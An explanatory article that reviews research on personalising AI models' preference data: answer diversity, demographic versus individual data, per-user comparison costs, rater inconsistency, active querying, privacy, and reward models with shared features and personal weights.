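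The 41% figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it doesn't mean that the models would disappoint the other 59%. The default was often the most popular option. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, against 25% for random choice. The researchers excluded these cases because the default answer usually leaned the same way as one of the others, which gave that side two of the four options. When these cases are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, although many people remain on the survival side, and scores are still evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational. The default style evidently suits many people, but a sizeable group prefers answers that the models seldom write.

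Preference data can capture preferences for such answers only if raters see them. Developers usually produce candidate answers by giving a model the same prompt several times and relying on randomness in its word choice for variety. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers generated this way included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When a user who was procrastinating asked to chat, GPT-4o wrote four replies that all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Increasing the randomness did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

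### Asking for different answers

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in context, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although they asked for neither kind specifically.

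Independent sampling would be a wasteful way to achieve this. If 4% of a model's answers to a prompt are traditional, the chance that four independent answers include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers, far more than a rater could reasonably compare.

The team then tested whether the more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and paired them with three different sets of answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater. In one run it always preferred the most traditional answer, in another the most secular-rational, and so on for each of the four values. The researchers tuned two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged how often each tuned model's answers expressed the chosen value more strongly than those of the original. A win rate of 50% means that tuning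 made no difference. These are the results for DPO on Llama 3.3 70B, after a first round of training to imitate the preferred answers:

| Value that GPT-4o preferred | Independent answers from one model | Original PRISM answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
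| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Drawing answers from 21 models instead of one barely helped, because the models' answers tend to favour the same values. Asking a single model for different answers helped a lot, even for self-expression, a value that models' answers already tend to favour.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect on retrained models as a rise in win rates from near chance to around 70–90%. But with the varied answers, win rates for secular-rational values were between 55% and 70%, while one model reached 96% for self-expression. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of retraining worked well for self-expression but hardly at all for survival values, where the win rates were 43% and 53%.

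Using GPT-4o both to choose the answers and to score the results is less circular than it sounds, because the experiment tests whether training can pick up the judge's preference from a given set of answers, and GPT-4o applied the same standard to all three sets. Its judgments matched human labels about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. But no human rated the tuned models, so the test doesn't show that people with traditional values would be happier with the result. GPT-4o also judged by one value at a time, whereas people have mixed motives and are inconsistent. The test covers only two dimensions, and the researchers consider the evidence for their remedy weaker than the evidence for the problem.

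### What Community Alignment still lacks for individuals

Community Alignment applies this remedy. Raters see three deliberately different answers and one default answer at the first turn, and four deliberately different ones at each later turn. But one model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes every answer, and the instruction asks only for diverse values. The answers may therefore differ little in length or assumed expertise, which raters also disagree about. If none of the four answers is technical, a nurse and a patient may pick the same one, and their recorded preferences will look more alike than they are.

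The prompts that many people judged also leave out some of the subjects on which personal preferences matter most. The team told the model that generated them to avoid topics including physical health, mental health and politics, so they would not include a question about an HbA1c result. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but there may then be no other rater's judgments of the same prompt to compare with theirs.

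Half of the raters made 67 comparisons or fewer, and more than half of all comparisons have no written reason. The written reasons are in English, a second language for most of the French, Italian and Brazilian raters. The team also offers a subset of raters with at least ten conversations each, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it contains only 1,850 people.

The dataset also doesn't include the people a developer will serve. It can show how preferences vary among its 3,603 raters and which preferences tend to occur together, but to learn a new user's preferences, the developer must either ask that person for judgements or guess from people who seem similar.

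## Must data come from each person, or is a group or role enough?

Collecting judgements from every user is slow and expensive, so a developer may prefer to collect data for everyone at once, for a demographic group such as women over 60, or for a role. A role can be the user's profession, a job the assistant performs (such as tutoring), or a fictional character it plays. These broader categories require fewer datasets and provide more judgements for each one, but they hide differences between people.

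| Unit | What it predicts well | What it misses | Datasets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Qualities that nearly all users want, such as correct facts | Preferences on which people differ | One |
| Demographic group | Differences between the averages of groups | Differences between members of a group | One for each combination of attributes |
| Role | The content, vocabulary and standards that a job calls for | Differences of taste and judgement among people in the same role | One for each role |
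| Individual | Choices like those the person has already made | Changes of mind, and subjects on which the person has given no judgements | One for each user, though each can be small |

Combining demographic traits quickly produces many groups. Six age bands, three genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 360 combinations. An even spread of PRISM's 1,500 participants would put about four people in each.

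People's reasons for preferring an answer overlap, which may make one dataset per user more practical than it sounds. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts these reasons into 21 categories. When fifty people judged the reasons behind choices that others had made on Chatbot Arena, they picked "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time. They were guessing at strangers' motives, so the true coverage may be lower. Even if the categories do cover most reasons, a developer still has to find out which ones matter to each user. There are about two million possible combinations if each category either matters to someone or doesn't.

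### What a demographic label predicts

Groups do differ on average. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analyses more than 7,500 PRISM conversations and reports that participants under 45 rated toxic answers and answers containing personal stories lower than older participants did.

But, as in the guessing game, a difference between groups helps a developer choose an answer only if the groups lean towards different answers. Suppose 60% of patients over 45 want a firm recommendation about their HbA1c result, while 55% of younger patients would rather hear the odds. If the groups are the same size, choosing by age instead of giving everyone the recommendation would raise the share of patients who get the answer they want from 52.5% to 57.5%, but the other 42.5% would still get the wrong one.

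Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared demographic labels with individual identities as predictors of people's ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters in the United States had judged, for example, how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and a code number for the rater.

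For raters whose other judgements were in the training data, the four attributes improved predictions a little, and the code number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the code number alone. For raters who were not in the training data, adding the attributes to the text made almost no improvement.

The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from the model recognizing individuals by their descriptions. If only one rater in the data is a woman in her seventies with a doctorate, that description identifies her, and the model can learn to associate it with her habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found the largest gains among raters with unique descriptions, and no consistent gain among those who shared a description with many others.

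Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, however, reported in 2023 that demographic attributes predicted individual ratings better than code numbers did. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports that richer combinations of attributes explain a substantial part of the variation between raters. But richer combinations are more likely to single out one person, so such a result supports collecting data by group only if it holds for raters who were not in the model's training data.

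Most of these ratings concern posts and emails. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested predictions of real people's choices between AI answers, using 378 PRISM participants. They showed Llama models of three sizes a prompt and two answers and asked which answer the participant had preferred. Some versions added the participant's demographic details. Others added a description inferred from the participant's past choices, examples of those choices, or both. These are the percentages of correct predictions, where guessing would give 50%:

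| Information available | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographic details | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Past choices (best version) | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

Demographic details helped the smallest model by about three points, but made no clear difference to the two larger models. Past choices helped the largest model most. All the figures are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five AI judges had disagreed, which removed the easy cases.

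The pooled reward model in the last row did best, with no information about who was choosing. It had learned from more than 40,000 examples of PRISM raters' preferences, whereas the median participant supplied only 22 pairs. A developer with so little data per person may gain more from pooling data across people than from any information about the user.

Longer demographic descriptions do not reliably improve a model's agreement with human raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can reduce it. The Community Alignment team's five-country survey showed that country is also a weak guide to a person's preferences. Kirk and colleagues report that users view systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from demographics.

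Labels are more useful for estimating averages. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) reports that adding raters' demographics consistently improved models' estimates of how offensive a crowd would find a text. Labels can also help predict attitudes closely tied to a person's circumstances. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), employees' age, gender, education and type of job predicted job satisfaction reasonably well, but were of limited use for predicting most of their other attitudes to work. But a model given only labels tends to make the members of a group too alike, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found for attitudes to retirement.

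### Practitioners and fantasy characters

A role looks more promising than a demographic label because it relates to how the person will use the answer. A nurse reads an HbA1c result to treat someone, and that purpose is a better guide to the answer she needs than her age is.

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, was an early attempt to build preference data around roles. The team thought it would be too difficult to collect preferences from many different people, so they chose four domains instead: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 questions as a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host and a poet, and took a fifth, ordinary answer to each question from an existing dataset. In each domain, they recorded the matching role's answer as preferred to the other four,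 so the researcher's answer was always preferred in academia. This produced four preference pairs per question in each domain, or about 52,000 pairs per domain, without any person choosing between answers.

The team then trained a reward model for each domain. The models averaged 83% accuracy when first trained on Anthropic's HH data and 78% without it, so general preference data helped them learn each role's preferences. Specialising made the models worse at predicting the general preferences in HH, but Cheng and colleagues reduced this decline by also training them to imitate the preferred answers.

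These voices are easy to tell apart because the instructions told the researcher to speak "rationally, logically, and rigorously" and the talk-show host to be funny. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what researchers want to read. The data equates how practitioners talk with how they want an assistant to talk to them, but a poet with a question about a tax form probably wants the answer in ordinary prose.

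Fictional characters avoid this problem, because their descriptions contain everything there is to know about them. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to invent ten characters for the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, along with 129 situations and three possible actions for each. GPT-4o then played each character and picked an action in every situation, making 1,290 choices. The characters' choices are directly comparable because they all face the same options.

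One of them, Grog, is a half-orc barbarian who enjoys battle and ignores rules. When he finds a sorcerer's tower, he can look for traps, call out and ask to talk, or explore the valley first, but none of these options suits him. A language model scored how well actions fitted each character, and the actions chosen for Grog averaged 2.87 out of 5, compared with 3.46 across all ten characters. A small model trained on Grog's choices proposed that he draw his sword and charge, and its actions for him averaged 3.30. Someone's choices among unsuitable options can still reveal a preference if they keep picking the boldest one.

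One description determines every choice Grog makes, so for Grog the role and the individual are the same. A profession determines far less about the people in it.

### When experts do the same job

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to reproduce the judgements of nine experts, one at a time. Three were researchers in language processing and six worked in the IT industry. All nine scored AI-generated business proposals on the same six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. The team adapted Llama 3.1 8B to each expert with a small number of that expert's scores and tested it on the rest, using 438 proposals in total. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched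 the expert's score exactly.

With no information about the expert, the model matched 2% to 34% of scores, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning on each expert's own scores raised the average from 16% to 33%, with individual experts ranging from 22% to 46%. These results suggest the experts applied quite different standards to the same job, but the evidence is indirect. An expert may be easy to match because they judge as the model does, or because they give most proposals the same score. The results also don't separate differences within each profession from differences between the two professions.

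If experts could write down their standards, a developer might not need many of their judgements. Lin and colleagues tested this with AlphaEdit, which inserts a piece of knowledge into a model by changing selected parameters. They first inserted information about each expert's background, then added the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, made no difference for one, and raised it by two points for another. When the team also added the experts' reasoning about examples, accuracy for seven experts was again lower than with background alone.

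The team attributes the result to tacit expertise, which people can use without being able to state it. The experts also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. But the technique may explain part of the result, because researchers developed this kind of editing mainly to change facts in a model, and it may work poorly with paragraphs of criteria. An ordinary prompt containing the same criteria might work better.

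The experts weren't consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score in only 37.5% of cases and changed it by one point in the rest. This makes the fine-tuned models' average of 33% look less poor. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than repeating an exact score, so people may be more consistent when they judge preference pairs.

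With AlphaEdit, prediction accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can judge technical validity largely from the proposal itself, while judging innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and on what the evaluator values. Role data may therefore be enough for some parts of a job but not others.

### Should an assistant follow its role's standards instead?

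In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a user's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They think the assistant should instead meet standards suited to its social role, just as people expect certain conduct from a good human assistant regardless of employer.

They argue in part that a rater who picks the more helpful or less harmful answer is judging how well each answer meets a standard, which may differ from what the rater would personally like. Preference pairs are then evidence of the standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this point and adds that the data doesn't update as users and the world change. This account of raters fits InstructGPT and HH well, but fits Community Alignment less well, because its raters went by their own opinions.

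The other part concerns preferences themselves, which change as people learn and reflect, and can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. People also sometimes want to harm others. A developer who trains on someone's preferences therefore has to decide which ones should count, and the preferences alone can't settle that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a learned reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort. For a general assistant, they propose an ideal of good assistance. Under this ideal, the assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and it informs hard choices without making them. It puts the user's values ahead of a passing request and may refuse to harm other people. Everyone with a stake in the system would help negotiate these standards, which would differ between roles.

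Supporters of personalisation can accept most of this. Gârbacea calls the choice between shared standards and personalisation a "false dichotomy", because an assistant can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping the same commitment to accuracy and safety.

A role's standards also can't specify what each person wants. A standard for explaining blood tests can require accuracy and clarity, but even with more data about the role, it can't determine whether a particular patient wants the odds or a firm recommendation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as separate from learning how to help given those preferences. Their ideal also requires personal data, since an assistant can't respect someone's values without knowing what they are.

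The remaining disagreement is about how to use a person's choices. Suppose a patient always picks the more reassuring of two answers about test results. An assistant trained to maximise that patient's reward would learn to reassure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat the same choices as evidence about the patient, who may be frightened. A good assistant could then explain a result more gently, without making it sound better than it is.

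## How much must each person provide, and what would it cost?

A personalised assistant needs judgements from many people to learn how preferences vary, and then some from each new user to learn what that user prefers. A developer pays for the first set once, but the cost of collecting judgements from each user grows with the number of users.

### More raters or more examples from each?

Barreto and colleagues work out how many raters and examples a developer needs before a model's results on its training data are a reliable guide to its results on everyone else. Suppose m randomly chosen raters each judge n examples. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its average loss on the training data differs from its average loss over all users by no more than

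(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm × (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

W, the variation within a person, is how much the loss varies across one rater's examples. B, the variation between people, is how much the average loss differs between raters. Only W is divided by n, so more examples from each rater reduce the effect of W but not of B. More raters reduce the effect of both.

For illustration, let W be 0.04, B be 0.01 and δ be 0.05, and let the developer have a budget of 10,000 examples:

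| Raters | Examples from each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Unlimited examples from the same 100 raters would reduce the gap only from 0.0426 to 0.0421. For any fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every example comes from a different rater.

The bound leaves out the cost of recruiting raters, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting so many may not be feasible. Community Alignment's raters, for instance, all went through a training phase. A standard formula from survey sampling includes the cost of adding a rater. If that cost equals the cost of F comparisons, the best number of examples per rater is about √(F × W/B), which is 11 with the values above and F = 30.

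This advice is also less suited to personalisation. Collecting one choice from each of 10,000 people is a good way to check a model that serves them all, but it can't show what any one of them wants. Even the shared part of a personalised system needs several choices from each rater, because a single choice can't show which preferences tend to occur in the same person. Each new user must then supply more examples, about 10 to 30 in Barreto and colleagues' tests with simulated users.

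### How many comparisons are enough?

Researchers mostly design their systems around how much data users might be willing to provide. Thonet and colleagues consider it practical to ask each user fewer than 100 questions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 50 preference pairs per new user in a test on Reddit summaries, though the raters in that dataset had each supplied about 3,750.

A few dozen pairs are too few to train a model for one person from that person's data alone. *EXACT* (2026) tested this on ten PRISM participants with about 20 pairs each. A reward model fitted separately to each participant predicted 50%, 55% or 59% of their other choices, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

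More data from each person does not necessarily improve predictions of their preferences. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) divided each person's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. They trained the shared part on 140 Community Alignment raters, then fitted the personal part for 60 others using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs from each. The personal part never improved predictions, even for raters with 200 or more pairs, and with five pairs it made them 1.2 percentage points worse. The shared part predicted new people's choices about three points better than an off-the-shelf reward model.

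Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect personal preferences. They altered the PRISM data so that two groups of participants had opposite, artificial preferences, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Strong, simple preferences would probably have shown up in the real data, but weaker preferences, or ones the method represents badly, could still have gone undetected. Until someone shows a clear benefit with real people, 30 or 100 comparisons per user is an assumption about what users will accept, and may not be enough to serve them better.

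### Paying raters and asking users

Suppose each person makes 100 comparisons at one minute each. Zhang and colleagues report that Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At those rates, the costs are:

| Comparisons per person | Cost per person | Cost for a million people | Total time for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $47–150 | $47–150 million | 1.7 million hours |
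| 30 | $14–45 | $14–45 million | 0.5 million hours |

One minute per comparison is a guess. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), people took about 25 seconds on average to compare food suggestions or pictures, but long answers to a medical question would take longer to read. Participants earned $1.80 for a session of about seven and a half minutes, or $14.40 an hour. At that rate, 100 one-minute comparisons would cost $24.

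Shared data is far cheaper than data collected from each user. At one minute each, Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons would have taken about 3,900 hours and cost between $110,000 and $350,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because raters read four answers for each comparison and explained many of their choices, and the team also paid for training and checks. But 100 comparisons from each of a million users would be 100 million comparisons, more than 400 times as many.

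A developer can't avoid this by hiring other people, because paid raters reveal their own preferences, not the users'. If users do the work unpaid, the developer saves money, but the users still spend 1.7 million hours, or about 830 years of full-time work.

Whether the comparisons are worth a user's time depends on how much the assistant improves. If a better fit saves five seconds of reading per answer, a user who spends 100 minutes on comparisons recovers that time after 1,200 answers, or four months at ten answers a day. At the same rate, a user who makes 30 comparisons recovers the time in about five weeks. Occasional users might never recover it.

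### Recipes and bad news

Gârbacea points out that a person's preferences shift with the task, their expertise, the urgency of the question and their emotional state. A hundred comparisons about recipes might show that someone likes brief, practical answers, but they would reveal little about how that person wants to be told about a worrying test result.

These differences multiply, so ten topics, three moods (relaxed, rushed and upset) and two languages make 60 combinations. Five comparisons for each combination would total 300, or five hours per person, while 100 comparisons per person would leave fewer than two for each. Gârbacea considers comprehensive coverage "economically infeasible" with current methods, since even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements.

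The problem is smaller if preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose being upset makes a person want gentler answers by the same amount on every topic and in both languages, and every other change of topic, mood or language also has a fixed effect. Then 13 numbers describe all 60 combinations: one starting point, nine adjustments for topic, two for mood and one for language. But someone who wants more detail when upset about money and less when upset about their health doesn't fit this pattern.

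Two recent benchmarks test how well assistants apply a known preference in a new situation. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) uses three months of conversations from Margin, an app for reading and annotation. In one case, a user corrected a product analysis to focus on who uses the product and how, rather than on market shares. Six weeks later the user asked about a different product without repeating the correction, which a good assistant should have remembered. *PairPref* (2026) also tests whether assistants apply a preference where it doesn't fit. It pairs cases that have the same preference and request but different situations, and the assistant should follow the preference in only one of them.

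People notice when an assistant applies personal information too widely. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, written with or without access to details about them. When the instructions encouraged the model to use those details whenever possible, participants preferred the answer without the details 49.3% of the time and the answer with them 34.6%.

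The number of topics a person's data covers therefore matters, as well as the number of comparisons. Half of Community Alignment's raters held 26 conversations or fewer. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that each conversation typically covers a single topic, so the median rater's 67 comparisons probably cover no more than about 26 topics. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that the cold-start problem returns even for long-standing users whenever a new task involves preferences that their earlier conversations didn't cover.

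### People contradict themselves

Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study judged some pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

This limits how accurate any model can be. If a person picks the answer they usually prefer with probability p, two independent judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. A model that always predicted each person's usual preference would then be right about 80% of the time. The limit is lower if people are certain about some pairs and indifferent about others. For example, if they chose firmly on 36% of pairs and at random on the other 64%, their judgements would also agree 68% of the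 time, but the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time.

Both figures are below Dong and colleagues' estimate of 90%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least ten points, but other evidence also suggests people are inconsistent. When Kirk and colleagues asked returning PRISM participants to rate and rank the same four models in one session, the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

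*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 683 cases in the original PRISM data where the same person scored nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

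Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases need different treatment. The person who rated the greeting probably had no real preference, so a developer should discard or downweight the scores. The person who rated the answer about West may have valued its balance on one occasion and disliked its evasiveness on another, so the scores contain some information. PRISM participants also scored replies alongside others, so a reply's score may have dropped because the others were better.

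A person who chooses inconsistently must make many more comparisons to reveal their preference. If someone choosing between cautious and direct answers picks their usual side 80% of the time, the majority of seven comparisons will match that side with more than 95% probability. If they pick it 60% of the time, reaching the same probability takes about 65 comparisons.

Developers can keep only the clearest choices, but each user must then make more comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained its model on 291 of its 821 usable judgements, those in which a participant strongly preferred one answer. At that rate, a user would have to make about 280 comparisons to supply 100 clear ones.

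Preferences also change. PRISM participants mostly still endorsed their broad wishes after two years, but a beginner who becomes an expert will want different explanations. A developer must therefore ask again from time to time, so some of the cost recurs.

### Choosing the next comparison

A system can reduce the number of comparisons by asking only about what it doesn't yet know. Suppose the roughly two million combinations of the 21 categories of reasons are all equally likely for a new user. The best possible comparison then rules out half of them, so identifying the right one takes at least 21 comparisons. If people's answers are only 80% reliable, each comparison provides at most 28% as much information, and the minimum rises to about 76.

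Pădurean and colleagues tested this idea with 960 people. Their system, UserAlign, generates a pool of candidate answers to one question and describes each as a list of numbers. It assumes that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each time the person chooses between two answers, the system discards every set of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. It then pairs the current favourite with the answer that could still beat it by the widest margin.

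For questions about food, the system chose from a pool of 20 answers. Participants who followed their own tastes then compared its final choice with the model's default answer:

| Comparisons made | Preferred the final choice when UserAlign chose the pairs | Preferred the final choice when the pairs were random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |

Five well-chosen comparisons did about as well as ten random ones. With ten comparisons, the advantage of well-chosen over random ones is less than twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. For pictures, choosing the pairs improved results by only one to three points.

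UserAlign treats every choice as reliable, which makes it fast, but one careless choice can rule out the right weights. It also starts over with each question. Ten comparisons might be reasonable for a design or an important letter, but they are a lot of work for deciding on dinner. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a system that instead builds one set of weights for a user across many prompts, each time choosing the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

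Bose and colleagues ask about qualities directly, such as how much detail a user wants. Their system first learns which preferences tend to go together, so an answer about detail also helps it predict whether the user wants worked examples. After five questions, the system gave answers that scored 80.8% for fit with simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the gain came from knowing how preferences are related. Adapting the questions to each user further reduced the number needed by only about one.

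### Storage, computing and privacy

What a system has learned about a person can take very little space to store. Thonet and colleagues represent each user's preferences with 20 weights, which take up about 80 bytes, or 80 megabytes for a million users. Storing a separate copy of a model with 8 billion parameters for each user would take about 16 gigabytes per user, or 16 million gigabytes for a million users.

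Using the weights is the larger expense. Thonet and colleagues fine-tune a model for each user by repeatedly generating answers, scoring them with that user's weights and training on the results. A developer can avoid this training by generating several answers to each request and showing the highest-scoring one, but every reply then costs several times as much.

Describing the user in the prompt needs no training, but it adds text to every request. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a summary of a person's background and past choices took 581 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, while the fine-tuned model needed ten learned tokens per person. For a million users who each send ten messages a day, the summaries would add 5.8 billion tokens a day, compared with 100 million for the learned tokens. Developers can reduce the extra processing by reusing earlier computation.

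Providing preference data also puts people's privacy at risk. A record of which answers someone prefers about faith, illness or money can reveal things they have never told anyone, and replacing their name with a code number offers little protection if the conversations identify them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked its participants to leave out sensitive information and didn't upload their full chat histories. These precautions protect people but leave the same kind of gaps as Community Alignment's shared prompts.

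Thonet and colleagues suggest keeping each person's choices on their own device and fitting the model there. Barreto and colleagues' design would also allow this, since it trains the shared part of the model centrally and needs only a short list of weights for each user. But a developer who never receives users' choices can't readily use them to improve the shared part, which benefits most from additional people's data.

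## How can a few judgements be combined with other people's data?

Thirty comparisons from a new user are too few to train a model from scratch, but the model can learn most of what it needs from other people's comparisons. Most methods use many raters' choices to learn which differences between answers matter to people, then use the new user's choices to work out which of those differences matter to that user.

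### One reward model per person

The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone. With unlimited data this would work very well, because nobody else's tastes could distort the result. But *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* puts the usual requirement at thousands of data points per model. At one minute per comparison, a user would need about 33 hours to make 2,000 comparisons.

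With less data, a large model memorises the examples. Thonet and colleagues retrained a language model with 3 billion parameters as a reward model for each of their ten Dungeons & Dragons characters, using 64 situations per character. The models picked the character's chosen action in 97.9% of the training situations but only 62.6% of new ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model with billions of parameters can fit 64 choices in many ways, most of which don't work for new situations.

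### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto and colleagues greatly reduce how much a system has to learn about each person. Their reward-feature model calculates user u's reward for answer y to prompt x as a weighted sum:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_d(u) × φ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a feature, a number that measures a property of the answer, such as its length. Each weight w(u) is how much user u likes that property, and is negative if the user dislikes it. The features are the same for everyone, and only the d weights differ from person to person.

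The developer first needs preference pairs from many raters, with a code number on every choice to identify the rater. A language model with d outputs calculates the features, and each rater has their own list of weights. For every pair, training adjusts both the features and that rater's weights to make the rater's choice more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. Because all the raters share the features, the features come to measure whatever properties best explain the group's choices. Nobody has to name these properties, and raters don't have to explain their choices.

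When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights. Each answer's features are now fixed numbers, so fitting the weights is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The calculation cannot get stuck on a solution that is worse than the best one, which makes it reliable with few examples.

Suppose there are two features, which happen to measure technical detail and firmness of recommendation. A patient makes three choices between answers about blood tests:

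| Choice | Technical detail (chosen minus rejected) | Firmness (chosen minus rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 |

The patient seems to like plain language and firm advice. They gave up some firmness to avoid technical detail in choice 2, and accepted more detail to get firmer advice in choice 3. If a and b are the two differences for each choice, the system looks for the weights that minimise

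−Σ ln sigmoid(w₁a + w₂b) + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

The last term penalises large weights. Some pairs of weights predict all three choices correctly, and scaling up such a pair always increases the probability the model assigns to those choices. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit, and the system's predictions about the patient's tastes would approach certainty after only three choices.

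The best weights are w₁ = −0.49 and w₂ = 0.47. If a new answer is less technical than its rival by 1 and firmer by 2, its reward is 0.49 + 0.94 = 1.43 higher, so the predicted chance that the patient picks it is 81%. For another pair like choice 2, the predicted chance is almost exactly 50%, because the three choices show the direction of both preferences but not which is stronger.

### How far ten examples go

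Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes they could control. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, its share of adverbs and its use of alliteration. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property and always chose the answer with the better total. The model learned its own 32 features from 60 simulated raters without seeing the 13 properties. The team then fitted weights for 500 new users and tested how often the model predicted their other choices:

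| Examples from each new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of choices, so personalising with five examples or fewer would have made predictions worse for these users. Most of the improvement came within the first 30 examples, although the figure for 30 has a margin of error of about eight points.

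The features also have to be learned from data that records who made each choice. When the team refitted only the pooled model's final layer for each new user, accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without any fitting. Suppose half of all raters like long answers and half dislike them. Length then doesn't help to predict an anonymous choice, so a pooled model is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and refitting the final layer can't add a missing feature.

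Barreto and colleagues also gave the ten examples to two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in the prompt. Both performed at about chance. The team suggests that the models ignored the examples and used their own standard for a good answer, which has little to do with adverbs or alliteration. In a follow-up, the simulated user always preferred the answer that GPT-4 had scored as more helpful. Gemini was then right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten.

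The instructions may have contributed to this failure. The models were told to judge two answers impartially and as objectively as possible, and were given the earlier choices only as a guide to the task. Telling them to predict this particular user's choice might have worked better.

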